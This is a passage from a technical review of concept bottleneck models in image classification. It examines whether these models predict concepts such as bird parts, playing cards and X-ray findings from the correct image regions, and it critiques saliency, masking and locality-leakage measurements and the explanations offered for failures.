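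This evidence was suggestive, but it consisted of a few photographs. Margeloiu and colleagues did not count how often a map missed the relevant part, and their conclusion that none of the concepts correspond to anything meaningful in the image goes beyond what their examples show. The leg is the clearer failure, because a perched bird's wing covers much of its body, so a map of the whole bird at least includes the right pixels for the wing.

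Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the test with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which tends to group relevance into regions instead of scattering it over single pixels. They trained four CBMs on CUB, one with independent training, one with sequential training and two with different forms of joint training. The concepts did not correspond to distinct regions in any of the models. Relevance covered most of the bird, and the eyes stood out most often. Concepts with similar predicted values had similar relevance maps. For example, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" both had values above 0.99 for the same wren and nearly the same map, although they describe different parts of the bird.

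CUB marks each body part with a point instead of an outline, so they measured the error as the distance from the brightest pixel of a concept's map to the point for the part the concept names. With LRP, this distance averaged around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide.

By that measure, the maps did better than chance, but perhaps no better than a map that always pointed to the middle of the photograph, where the bird usually is. On average, two random points in a square of this size are 156 pixels apart, and a random point is 114 pixels from the centre.

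### How far can saliency maps be trusted?

A map that misses the leg could mean that the model ignores the leg or that the saliency method is inaccurate. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves wrote that existing methods may be poorly suited to CBMs. The distances in the 2023 study by Furby and colleagues support this doubt. For most body parts, Integrated Gradients put the brightest pixel about a third further from the correct part than LRP or plain gradients did. All three methods were applied to the same model, so the difference must come from the methods.

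Alshami and colleagues found that the choice of saliency method can change which model looks best. The table extends the earlier CUB comparison of how much positive saliency falls inside the marked region. It adds more models and a third method, Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. MCBM is a CBM variant designed to keep extra information out of the concept values.

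| Model | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 28% | 65% | 22% |
| CEM | 40% | 68% | 29% |
| MCBM | 26% | 53% | 29% |
| Three hard CBMs | 34–38% | 65–68% | 26–29% |

MCBM comes last with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but ties for first with Input×Gradient.

The high scores in the middle column are the least trustworthy. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputed its saliency maps. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly, but those from Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. A map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network mostly reflects the image, so it is weak evidence about what the model learned.

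Grad-CAM has a different weakness. In a deep network, the features at one position of its grid can carry information from elsewhere in the image. A bright spot over the tail therefore doesn't prove that the information came from the tail.

Alshami and colleagues also tested PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, two datasets with outlines of object parts. Every combination of model and method scored low, between 11% and 23% on PartImageNet and between 5% and 10% on Pascal-Part. However, a map spread evenly over an image scores the share of the image that the part covers, so if a part covers 2% of the image, a score of 5% is better than chance, though still poor. Alshami and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller parts in Pascal-Part make the test harder.

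### Newer measurements of location

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* They tested twelve existing types of CBM on six datasets. All the models were built on the image network of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. For each concept that was present and visible, they centred a 90 × 90 pixel window on the peak of the Grad-CAM map and counted a hit if the window touched the marked region. The table gives the hit rates for three of the models.

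| Dataset | Content | Sequential CBM | Joint CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Birds | 56% | 53% | 47% |
| PACO-LVIS | Everyday objects | 52% | 45% | 53% |
| Pascal-Part | Animals and objects | 56% | 60% | 56% |
| MonuMAI | Historic buildings | 65% | 50% | 62% |
| FunnyBirds | Computer-generated birds | 88% | 70% | 78% |
| CelebA | Faces | 86% | 86% | 87% |

These rates look much better than the 5–10% that Alshami and colleagues found on Pascal-Part, but a hit is easier to achieve here because the window covers 16% of a 224-pixel image. A randomly placed window would touch a square part covering 1% of the image about a quarter of the time. For parts smaller than that, the three comparison models that Yan and colleagues examined had hit rates of 39% to 52%. They acknowledge that the window accepts peaks beside the part, so a stricter test would produce lower rates.

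The score comes from a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues. According to Saralajew and colleagues, that study found that most concepts in standard CBMs failed the test on CUB, with eight image networks.

Yan and colleagues also show that concept performance is a poor measure of whether a model uses the right part of the image. They trained the same architecture with and without extra guidance from marked regions. On CUB, the hit rate was 98% with the guidance and 18% without it, but the mean average precision for concepts (a score for how well a model ranks images that have a concept above those that don't) was almost the same, at 32.0% with the guidance and 32.8% without it.

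Saralajew and colleagues avoided saliency methods by building a CBM that computes each concept score from image patches of 33 × 33 pixels. The highest-scoring patch sets the concept's score, so its position is known exactly. They trained the model on CUB's usual class-level labels and measured how often that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct part, in images 224 pixels wide. They included only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present and whose part was visible.

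| Part named by the concept | Highest-scoring patch close to it |
|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% |
| Wing | 21% |
| Body | 18% |
| Leg | 3% |
| Tail | 1% |

A random point would land that close to a given part about 7% of the time, so the model did worse than chance for legs and tails. Its scores for those parts came from elsewhere, most often the head. The pattern was less extreme when Saralajew and colleagues trained the model on the crowd workers' labels for each photograph.

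This is the clearest evidence that concept predictions can come from the wrong part of the image, because it doesn't rely on a saliency method. It applies directly only to a CBM built from patches. Saralajew and colleagues could not run the same test on standard CBMs and CEMs because those models combine information from the whole image.

### Locality leakage and masking

Raman and colleagues instead changed parts of the image and observed the concept predictions. They use the idea of a concept's local region, which is the smallest part of the input that is enough to tell whether the concept is present, such as the tail for "tail colour". A model respects locality if its prediction for a concept depends only on that region. For a concept such as a bird's overall size, the region may be the whole image, in which case the test can't detect a violation of locality.

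Let Lⱼ(x) be the local region of concept j in image x, and gⱼ(x) the predicted value of that concept, between 0 and 1. Locality leakage is

(1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|,

where k is the number of concepts and the maximum is over all images x′ that are identical to x inside Lⱼ(x). In words, it is the largest change in a prediction that someone could cause by altering only irrelevant pixels, averaged over the concepts. A score of 0 means that irrelevant pixels have no influence, and a score of 1 means that they can reverse every prediction completely.

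Masking uses a milder change. Let M(x, j) be the image x with the local region of concept j painted over in one colour, and let Sⱼ be the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of concept j. The two masking scores are

relevant masking = (1/k) Σⱼ |gⱼ(M(x, j)) − gⱼ(x)|

and

irrelevant masking = (1/k) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σ |gⱼ(M(x, j′)) − gⱼ(x)|, with the inner sum over all j′ in Sⱼ.

Relevant masking measures how much the prediction for "tail colour" changes when the tail is masked, and irrelevant masking measures how much it changes when another part, such as the beak, is masked. A model that predicts each concept from the relevant part of the image should have a high relevant score and an irrelevant score near 0. Raman and colleagues define a third metric, locality intervention, which compares predictions for different real images.

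### What makes locality leakage worse?

Raman and colleagues studied leakage under controlled conditions by drawing images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a square or a triangle. Every position has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes are independent, so the pixels at one position don't help a model predict the concepts at another. The researchers searched for the most damaging x′ by repeatedly adjusting the irrelevant pixels in the direction that changed the prediction most.

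They trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers, all of which predicted every concept perfectly. Locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every network and above 0.9 in those with seven layers. Leakage in the seven-layer networks still reached 1.0 when the researchers kept the number of parameters constant across depths, and also when they kept the receptive field constant (the area of the image that can affect one unit). Depth itself therefore seems to matter in convolutional networks. In fully connected networks, however, leakage generally fell with depth and sometimes rose with width, although the results varied widely between runs.

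Changes to training didn't solve the problem:

- With early stopping, leakage was lower only while the network was still making mistakes. After 30 or more passes through the data, accuracy was perfect and leakage was at least 0.9.
- An ℓ₂ penalty, which discourages large weights, reduced leakage to about 0.5 at its strongest setting but also reduced accuracy.
- Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading images to the training process, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9. For networks with six or seven layers it was at least 0.8.

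These scores describe a worst case. They show that irrelevant pixels can change a concept prediction, but not that they normally do. The formula puts no limit on the values of the irrelevant pixels. Suppose a model relies almost entirely on the correct shape but gives one background pixel a weight of 0.001. Setting that pixel to −10,000 would lower the concept's logit by 10, which is enough to turn a probability of 99% into less than 1%. The model would have a leakage near 1 even though the background has almost no effect on its predictions in practice. Raman and colleagues also tried penalizing large changes to the image and still found slightly altered images with leakage near 1, so extreme pixel values don't fully explain the high scores. But neural networks in general are vulnerable to carefully chosen small changes, so this result doesn't show that irrelevant pixels normally affect predictions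 either.

### What happens when the relevant part disappears?

Masking is closer to normal use. Raman and colleagues tested it on CUB and on COCO, a set of images of everyday scenes, using ten COCO objects as concepts. In COCO, they painted over the box around an object. In CUB, they painted over the area around the point that marks a body part, except for pixels closer to another part.

On CUB, a dataset of bird images, hiding the relevant part changed a standard CBM's predictions by 0.113 on average, and hiding an irrelevant part changed them by 0.107. On COCO, which shows everyday scenes, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095. So the predictions on COCO depended somewhat more on the relevant object than on other objects, while those on CUB depended almost as much on irrelevant parts as on relevant ones.

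The relevant scores measure changes in predicted values, not accuracy, so the paper's description of them as a loss of at most 15% in accuracy is doubtful. Raman and colleagues also stress that both scores are low, but even a perfect model might score low, because most CUB concepts are absent from any given bird. Suppose a perfect model always uses the correct part and predicts "absent" when that part is hidden. Hiding the part then changes the value from 1 to 0 for the one concept in ten that is present and leaves the other nine at 0, so the average change is 0.10. If the model falls back on a probability of 10% instead, the average is 0.18. A relevant score of 0.113 is therefore about what a perfect model might achieve. The problem is the irrelevant score of 0.107, which should be close to 0.

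More detailed results point to the same problem. Hiding the belly changed predictions about the back by about 0.10, roughly as much as it changed predictions about the belly. Filling the hidden area with average pixel values instead of black made no real difference. For tail concepts that the model had predicted with at least 75% confidence, Raman and colleagues also covered larger and larger areas around the tail. Even masks with a radius of 30% of the image's width barely changed those predictions. This test avoids the problem with absent concepts if the model was confident that the tail concepts were present, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it was.

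Alshami and colleagues decided against tests of this kind because a painted patch is itself artificial. A black disc could slightly disturb every prediction, wherever the disc is placed, and so produce similar relevant and irrelevant scores. But disturbance alone can't explain a confident prediction about a tail that is no longer visible.

### Do newer CBM variants respect locality?

Raman and colleagues compared the standard CBM with CEMs and two other variants. Probabilistic CBMs (ProbCBMs) use vectors, as CEMs do, but represent the uncertainty in each vector with a normal distribution. Label-free CBMs obtain their concepts from a language model and need no concept labels. The last column below is the difference between the two masking scores.

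| Data | Model | Locality leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Standard CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 | 0.448 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 | 0.025 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.055 |
| CUB | Standard CBM | – | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | – | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| CUB | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
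| CUB | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| COCO | Standard CBM | – | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| COCO | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

They conclude that CEMs and ProbCBMs can reduce the problem, and they recommend both to practitioners. The leakage scores support this, but the masking scores for the same images of shapes suggest the opposite. The standard CBM has the worst possible leakage score but separates relevant from irrelevant masks far better than the other models.

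Its relevant score of 0.500 is what a perfect model would get. Each position has one concept present and one absent. If a model gives both concepts a probability of 0.5 when the shape is hidden, both values change by 0.5. If it predicts "absent" for both, one value changes by 1 and the other by 0, which also averages 0.5. Its irrelevant score of 0.052 is close to the ideal of 0. For the CEM and the ProbCBM, hiding the wrong shape changed the prediction almost as much as hiding the right one. These numbers need some caution because, according to the caption of the paper's own table, the researchers did not evaluate masking on the synthetic data.

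The two metrics can disagree because leakage measures the effect of the worst possible change to the irrelevant pixels, while masking measures the effect of a single plain change. The standard CBM's predictions could stay the same under an ordinary black patch but change under a specially designed pattern. Leakage also doesn't measure whether a model uses the correct region. A model that always gave every concept a probability of 0.5 would have a perfect leakage score of 0, although it would ignore the image. Less extreme probabilities lower the score too. If a model's predictions always stay between 0.2 and 0.8, its leakage can't exceed 0.6, whichever part of the image it uses. This may explain some of the ProbCBM's advantage.

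The scores on real photographs also need careful reading. On CUB, CEMs and ProbCBMs have lower irrelevant scores than the standard CBM, but their relevant scores are just as low. Their predictions hardly change whichever part of the image the researchers hide, which suggests that they are insensitive to the region rather than better at using the right one. Raman and colleagues write that ProbCBMs have a larger gap between the two scores than the standard CBM on COCO. The ratio is larger (3.0 compared with 1.5), but the difference is smaller (0.016 compared with 0.049).

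### Blurred, deleted and altered parts

Saralajew and colleagues avoided the problem with absent concepts when they tested CEMs on CUB. They blurred the named part only for concepts that were present, so a model that relied on that part should have become much less confident. The CEM's concept probability fell by just 0.034 on average, which was 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area and 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated part of the bird.

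The same blurring changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the blurred part mattered to the species prediction even though the value of the concept that names it hardly changed. This mismatch is a real fault because someone reading the concept values couldn't tell why the model had changed its answer.

Their patch-based CBM reacted much more strongly. On its scale from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. But most of this effect came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the score of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring any other part lowered the score of that part's concepts by only 0.135.

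Concept scores in label-free CBMs also change little when the concept is removed from the image. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, marked where concepts appear in a sample of images, deleted those regions and compared the concept scores before and after. According to Saralajew and colleagues, who cite the study, existing label-free models kept 87 to 90% of the original score.

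Researchers can also replace a part instead of hiding it. Alshami and colleagues used SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in which one attribute of a known species differs from its normal form. A model that looks at the altered part should detect the new attribute and stop reporting the old one. The standard CBM detected the new attribute in 28% of cases, and five other models did so in 31 to 34%, all of which Alshami and colleagues describe as below chance. The standard CBM stopped reporting the old attribute in 61% of cases, and the others did so in 50 to 59%. These images contain no black patches or blurred areas, so the usual objection to masking doesn't apply. However, some of the errors may come from differences between the synthetic images and the photographs used in training.

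Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, also altered images, but their results don't show which part of the image concept predictions depend on. They applied ten kinds of damage, such as noise, fog and missing pixels, to images given to three CBMs built on CLIP. At the highest severity, the concept with the highest standardized score changed in 82 to 91% of ImageNet images and 89 to 100% of CUB images, averaged over the kinds of damage. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the explanations, but most of the damage affects the whole image, so even a model that used only the correct part could fail. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not directly assess whether the explanations are faithful.

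The numbers also depend on how the models rank concepts. One of the three, DCBM, has 2,048 concepts on ImageNet, and their values differ so little that a change of 0.00008 in one concept's value lowered its standardized score from 4.4 to 1.6. So a new top concept doesn't necessarily mean that the model has started to use a different part of the image.

### Locality and concept leakage are different problems

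Locality leakage concerns which part of the image a concept prediction depends on. It is separate from concept leakage, where the predicted value contains information beyond the concept itself.

Leakage and failures of locality can each occur without the other. A model could use only the belly to predict "white belly", but output 0.91 for one white-bellied species and 0.97 for another because their feathers differ slightly. This prediction respects locality, but its value leaks information about the species. Another model could identify the species from the head and output exactly 1 or 0 depending on whether that species has a white belly. It would ignore the belly, but its output would contain no more information than a correct concept label.

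Margeloiu and colleagues found clear concept leakage when they trained CBMs to grade knee X-rays using only one of the ten concepts at a time. For one concept, predicting the severity grade from its true value gave a typical error of 0.80, but a jointly trained model with a single unit for that concept had an error of 0.47. The model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42. The single unit must have carried much information about severity that the concept itself did not contain. The test did not show whether that information came from the right part of the knee.

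Raman and colleagues show the reverse in their images of shapes. They used two existing impurity scores, which measure how much the predicted concepts reveal about other concepts. Both scores stayed low at every network depth. One was between 0.05 and 0.10, and the other was between 0.41 and 0.47, where values up to about 0.5 indicate no impurity. But locality leakage varied widely between the three-layer and seven-layer networks.

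Remedies for concept leakage don't necessarily improve locality either. One of them adds a direct connection from the image to the answer, so that the concept values no longer need to carry extra information. When Raman and colleagues tried this, locality leakage in the networks with five and seven layers remained near 1. Hard CBMs have almost no concept leakage because they round each concept prediction to 0 or 1, but rounding doesn't affect which pixels produced the prediction. In the Grad-CAM maps that Alshami and colleagues computed on CUB, only 34 to 38% of the positive saliency fell on the correct part for hard CBMs, compared with 26 to 40% for models that pass on soft values.

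## Why do models predict concepts from the wrong region?

Hu and colleagues often blame misplaced concept predictions on inaccurate concept labels or on an unclear relationship between concepts and input features. Furby and colleagues had proposed nearly the same explanation in 2024, and they tested part of it on playing cards and chest X-rays. There are three main candidate causes:

- Some labels are wrong, so the right part of the image does not always predict the label.
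- Some concepts nearly always occur together, so another part of the image predicts the label equally well.
- The training loss scores only the predicted value and has no term for location.

### What the loss leaves open

The concept loss Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) depends only on the predicted value and the label. Suppose every lamp in a training set has both a shade and a stem. A shade detector and a stem detector then give the same output for every training image, so they have the same loss and training does not favor the shade detector. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a CEM correctly predicts a lamp's shade, but the saliency map peaks on the stem.

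*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) also suggests that a model can be accurate without using the right part of the image. Its CBM for CUB has a separate attention component for each body part. The model classifies birds about as well with or without the marked positions of the parts, but it needs an extra loss based on some of those positions to locate the parts correctly.

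The missing location term cannot fully explain why models use the wrong region. When Raman and colleagues trained a standard CBM on shapes that appeared independently of one another, masking the right shape changed its predictions far more than masking a wrong one. For a model to rely on the wrong region, something there must also predict the label.

A short calculation shows what random label errors could add. Let a be the share of images in which the substitute agrees with the true concept, and γ the share of labels that are flipped. The right region agrees with the labels in 1 − γ of the images, and the substitute agrees in a(1 − γ) + (1 − a)γ. The right region's advantage is therefore

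(1 − a)(1 − 2γ).

If the substitute is right 95% of the time, the real feature predicts the labels better by 5 percentage points when the labels are clean, 3 points at 20% noise and 1 point at 40%. Random errors make the two harder to distinguish, but the real feature remains the better predictor as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. If the substitute always agrees with the concept, the real feature has no advantage even with perfect labels.

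### Playing cards with correct labels

Furby and colleagues generated pictures of three playing cards on a random background, varying the cards' position, size and rotation. The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the hand in Three Card Poker. They made three versions of the dataset, each with 10,000 images, and used 70% of the images for training.

In the "random cards" version, they drew any three cards from the full pack of 52, which allows 22,100 combinations. In "poker cards", they chose the combinations so that each type of hand was about equally common. "Class-level poker cards" used only 11 cards and one fixed combination for each hand:

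| Hand | Cards in every image of that hand |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2, 3 and 4 of hearts |
| Three of a kind | 4 of clubs, 4 of diamonds, 4 of spades |
| Straight | 3 of hearts, 4 of clubs, 5 of diamonds |
| Flush | 4, 6 and 9 of diamonds |
| Pair | 5 of clubs, 5 of diamonds, 10 of hearts |
| High card | 4 of spades, 5 of diamonds, 10 of hearts |

They trained each CBM five times and used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compute the concept saliency maps. For each concept, they measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct card. A map with relevance spread evenly across the cards would score about 33%. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design without concept labels.

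| Training data | Concept accuracy | Positive relevance on the correct card |
|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 99.93% | Mostly 70–80% |
| Poker cards | 99.91% | Mostly 70–80% |
| Class-level poker cards | 99.99% | Low for most cards, high for three |
| Poker cards, no concept labels | 50.25% | About 30–40% |

Every card labeled "present" is visible in its image, so the labels are correct in all three versions. The class-level models still used the wrong cards for most concepts, so co-occurrence is enough to cause the problem without label noise. The task labels can't explain it either, because the concept predictors measured here were trained only on concept labels.

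With only six hands, a network can recognise the hand from one or two distinctive cards and then predict all three. This helps explain why eight of the 11 cards did not get a high share of the relevance for their own concept. Furby and colleagues write that the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts always appear together, but their list of hands also includes the 3 in the straight. Only two pairs of cards are inseparable: the 2 and 4 of hearts, and the 6 and 9 of diamonds. Four of the eight cards (the 3 and 10 of hearts and the 4 and 5 of diamonds) appear in a set of hands that no other card shares, so the problem can occur without an inseparable pair.

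The three exceptions were the 4 of spades, the 4 of clubs and the 5 of clubs. Furby and colleagues consider the result for the 5 of clubs inflated, because the maps for the 5 of diamonds and the 10 of hearts also highlighted that card. Both cards are present whenever the 5 of clubs is, so the model can use it as a substitute for them. A model that used one card for every concept would get a high score for that card's concept and low scores for the others.

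Weaker co-occurrence did not visibly worsen localization. In the poker data, only 48 different straight flushes appeared across 1,166 training images, about 24 times each. In those images, the 5 and 7 of hearts are enough to infer the 6 between them. But the same cards also appeared in many other combinations, and the models located them as well as models trained on random cards did.

The experiment has two limitations. First, the class-level version had fewer cards as well as fewer combinations, although fewer cards should have made the concepts easier to learn. Second, the evidence consists of saliency maps. A stronger test would be to replace one card in an image and check which predictions change.

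Furby and colleagues conclude that accurate labels and varied combinations are both critical. Their card experiments support the claim about variety but do not test the one about accuracy, because none of the versions contains wrong labels.

### Chest X-rays outlined by radiologists

Furby and colleagues then trained CBMs on CheXpert, using 13 of its observations as concepts and "no finding" as the task label. The training labels came from the software that reads radiologists' reports, so some of them are wrong. Concept accuracy averaged about 75%. To check whether the predictions relied on the right part of the image, they used outlines that two radiologists had drawn for another study and measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside them.

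Even for the best-located concept, the average share of relevance inside the outline was just under 40%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 70–80% for playing cards, because the X-ray measure counts relevance anywhere in the image, while the card measure counts only relevance on the three cards. A map that spread relevance evenly over the X-ray would score the share of the image that the outline covers. Furby and colleagues also used Guided Grad-CAM, the method whose maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomised.

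To study co-occurrence, one paper made class-level versions of an X-ray dataset by keeping only the images with the most common combination of three, four or five positive labels. In the original dataset, different concepts had different saliency maps for the same X-ray, but in the class-level versions, the maps for all the concepts present in an X-ray highlighted similar areas.

The numerical scores were less clear. The original version did better for consolidation and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), but the class-level versions did better for lung opacity. Furby and colleagues give the same explanation as for the 5 of clubs, that a model using one area for every concept will score well on the concept that belongs there.

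These results fit the co-occurrence explanation, but they are weaker evidence than the card results. The class-level versions had only 44,974, 21,760 and 636 images, compared with 223,414 in the original training set, and their average concept accuracy was only 58 to 64%. The comparison also does not isolate label noise, because all the versions take their labels from the same software. The low scores on the original dataset could come from wrong labels, from conditions that often occur together in patients, or from the saliency method.

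### Why birds cannot separate the causes

CUB's class-level labels have both co-occurring concepts and label errors. Concepts co-occur because every photograph of a species gets the same list of labels, just as each class-level hand has three fixed cards. Some labels are wrong because the list includes features that some photographs do not show.

Suppose a species has a striped tail that is hidden in 30% of its photographs, but every photograph is labelled as showing stripes. A model that reports stripes only when they are visible will match 70% of the labels, while one that recognises the species from its head can match all of them. Unlike random flips, these labelling errors make the head a better predictor of the label than the tail, but only because the head reveals the species. Raman and colleagues suggest that hidden parts may be why their models inferred tail colour from features such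 as chest colour.

Errors of this kind are a minority of the disagreements between crowd workers' labels and class-level labels in CUB. Saralajew and colleagues found that in about 65% of the disagreements, the crowd worker had marked a concept as present and the class-level label was "absent". The other 35% amount to about seven labels per photograph. Some of those involve hidden parts, and in others the worker may have chosen a different colour term.

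Saralajew and colleagues also trained their patch-based CBM on each kind of label. The table shows how often the highest-scoring patch was close to the part the concept names.

| Part | Class-level labels | Workers' labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| All parts | 42% | 48% |

The workers' labels made the model rely less on the head, but it still did only slightly better than chance on a stricter test. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the patch was closer to the named part than to another part with the same kind of feature. It was closer 52% of the time with class-level labels and 57% with the workers' labels, where chance is 50%.

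This comparison cannot show which cause matters more, because changing the labels alters several things at once. Birds of the same species no longer have identical labels, and hidden parts are less likely to be labeled "present". The workers' own mistakes also enter the training data, and Saralajew and colleagues gave uncertain labels less weight.

They also measured how much information the concept values contain about the species, by training a simple classifier to predict the species from those values alone. It was right 72% of the time when the concept predictor could use the whole image, 43% when it used patches of 33 × 33 pixels and 16% with patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on the species labels raised the classifier's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. A wide view of the image and task labels can therefore both help a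 model infer concepts from the species. A model can also rely on the wrong region without either, since the one that relied so heavily on the head used small patches and no task labels.

### Birds with one feature changed

If a model infers concepts from the species, it should fail when a bird has an unusual feature for its species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 synthetic bird images covering 768 pairings of a species with a feature it normally lacks, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Alshami and colleagues later used this set to test six CBMs. Image generators often draw an ordinary blue jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown, so the researchers behind *SUB* generated two images together, one of the species and one of a bird with the desired feature, and kept the two similar during the early steps of generation. They then used a vision-language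 model and human reviewers to remove images in which the change had failed.

For the blue jay with the yellow crown, a CBM predicted exactly the concepts that blue jays have in the training data, including "blue crown". Bader and colleagues report that CBMs could not reliably detect the changed features, whether they were trained on class-level labels or on labels for each image. They conclude that the models infer concepts from the predicted class.

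This result supports the co-occurrence explanation, because the test images break the combinations that the models learned. It also suggests that labeling each photograph separately is not enough to make models use the right region. Even with perfect labels, most blue jays in a training set would have blue crowns, so a model could still predict crown color well from the rest of the bird. But both kinds of CUB label contain errors, so the test does not rule out label noise as a contributing cause.

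### How well other concepts can replace the right one

Raman and colleagues make the co-occurrence argument theoretically. If every fruit in a dataset is a cherry, a model can predict "circular fruit" by detecting "red fruit". Their Theorem 6.1 extends this to concepts that are correlated but do not always occur together.

Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly and needs to predict another concept, cⱼ. Call it a cue when a known concept cᵢ has a particular value r that makes a value q of cⱼ likely. The theorem assumes there are s cues that satisfy two conditions:

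- P(cⱼ = q | cᵢ = r) ≥ 1 − α, so each cue is wrong at most a share α of the time.
- P(cᵢ = r) ≥ β, so each cue occurs in at least a share β of the examples.

It concludes that some predictor can use only the known concepts and have an error rate of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The proof uses a predictor that checks the cues in order and predicts cⱼ from the first one that occurs. If none occurs, it predicts "absent". α covers mistakes made when a cue occurs, and (1 − β)ˢ is meant to cover the examples with no cue.

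With α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the error rate is at most 0.05 + 0.7⁵ = 21.8% with five cues and 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ = 7.8% with ten. If a concept is present in 10% of images, always predicting "absent" has a 10% error rate, so the five-cue bound is worse than this baseline and the ten-cue bound is only slightly better.

The term (1 − β)ˢ also requires the cues to be independent, an assumption the theorem does not state, because the proof multiplies the probabilities that the individual cues are missing. If all ten cues always occur together, the chance that none occurs is 70%, the same as for a single cue.

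A counterexample shows that this matters. Suppose ten known concepts are exact copies of one another, each present in 30% of images, and the unknown concept is present in 95% of those images and in half of the others. The best possible prediction from the copies is wrong in 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 36.5% of images, far above the theorem's bound of 7.8%.

The proof also assumes that a cue is just as reliable when the earlier cues are missing. A version that needs neither assumption is

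error ≤ α × (p₁ + … + pₛ) + P(no cue occurs),

where pᵤ is the probability of cue u. Many bird concepts are far from independent. A white belly and a white breast often occur together, for example, so the second adds little if the first is already known.

The basic argument still holds after this correction. If the known concepts identify the species, they determine every other class-level label, so a predictor can use only the known concepts and make no errors. But the theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it when the right part of the image is visible and easier to use.

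### Do more combinations help?

Raman and colleagues also tested whether a wider variety of concept combinations improves predictions. They used the metric they call locality intervention, which compares predictions for real images that have the same label for a concept. For an image xᵢ, it is

(1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(xₗ) − gⱼ(xᵢ)|,

where k is the number of concepts and the maximum is over all images xₗ in the dataset with cₗⱼ = cᵢⱼ. If one white-bellied bird gets a probability of 0.95 for "white belly" and another gets 0.60, the difference is 0.35. The metric uses the largest such difference for each concept and averages over the concepts, so a low score means that predictions stay consistent when other features change.

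Raman and colleagues trained models on 25 to 100% of the concept combinations in three datasets: images with eight shapes, CUB and COCO. The scores fell as the number of combinations rose. With half of the combinations, the score had fallen to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. They therefore recommend large datasets with diverse combinations of concepts.

That is sensible advice, but the metric does not directly measure location. It holds the concept's label fixed while the pixels that show the concept vary. One white belly may be in bright light and another half hidden by a branch, so a model that uses only the belly could still give them different probabilities. Conversely, a model that recognised every class-level poker hand from two of its cards could make every prediction with near certainty. It would then score close to 0 even though it predicted the third card from the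 other two.

Removing combinations also removes training images, so some of the improvement from using more combinations may come from having more data. In CUB, using half of the combinations means leaving out roughly half of the species. The experiment shows that predictions become more consistent when the training data is more varied, but the playing card results are better evidence that predictions use the right part of the input.

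### Correlation can also be useful

Other researchers treat correlations between concepts as useful. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that interventions improved accuracy more when concepts were more strongly correlated. *ReCBM* (2026) starts from training-set statistics and learns which concepts tend to share the same state, which imply others and which exclude one another. It uses these relationships to raise or lower uncertain predictions.

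Inferring a concept from other evidence can make sense when the feature is hidden, since a birdwatcher may also infer the colour of a tail from the species. Raman and colleagues object that the user can no longer tell from such a prediction whether the feature is in the image, and that the prediction becomes less reliable when unrelated features change. An inferred value may be accurate and still be a misleading explanation. Furby and colleagues advise avoiding correlations between concepts unless they are intended. Heidemann and colleagues (2023), cited by Bader and colleagues, found that CBMs have particular trouble recognising attributes when concepts are highly correlated.

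The effect of label errors on which part of the image a model uses is much less clear. Park and colleagues and Penaloza and colleagues deliberately flipped concept labels, but they mainly measured the effects on accuracy, the quality of concept predictions and the success of interventions. No published experiment appears to have added errors to concept labels and then measured whether predictions relied on a different part of the image. Hu and colleagues claim that the mismatch is often due to inaccurate labels. This is plausible for hidden parts in CUB, but it lacks direct experimental support like that from the playing cards.

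## Can a model be made to look at the right region?

Varied training data helped models find the right playing card, but developers can't arrange bird parts or lung conditions in arbitrary combinations. They can instead give a model each concept's location, or restrict which parts of the input it can use to predict the concept. Either approach can move saliency maps to the right region, sometimes with only a few dozen marked images. Developers need a separate test to check whether the predictions then depend on that region.

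### Boxes and cut-outs from a detector

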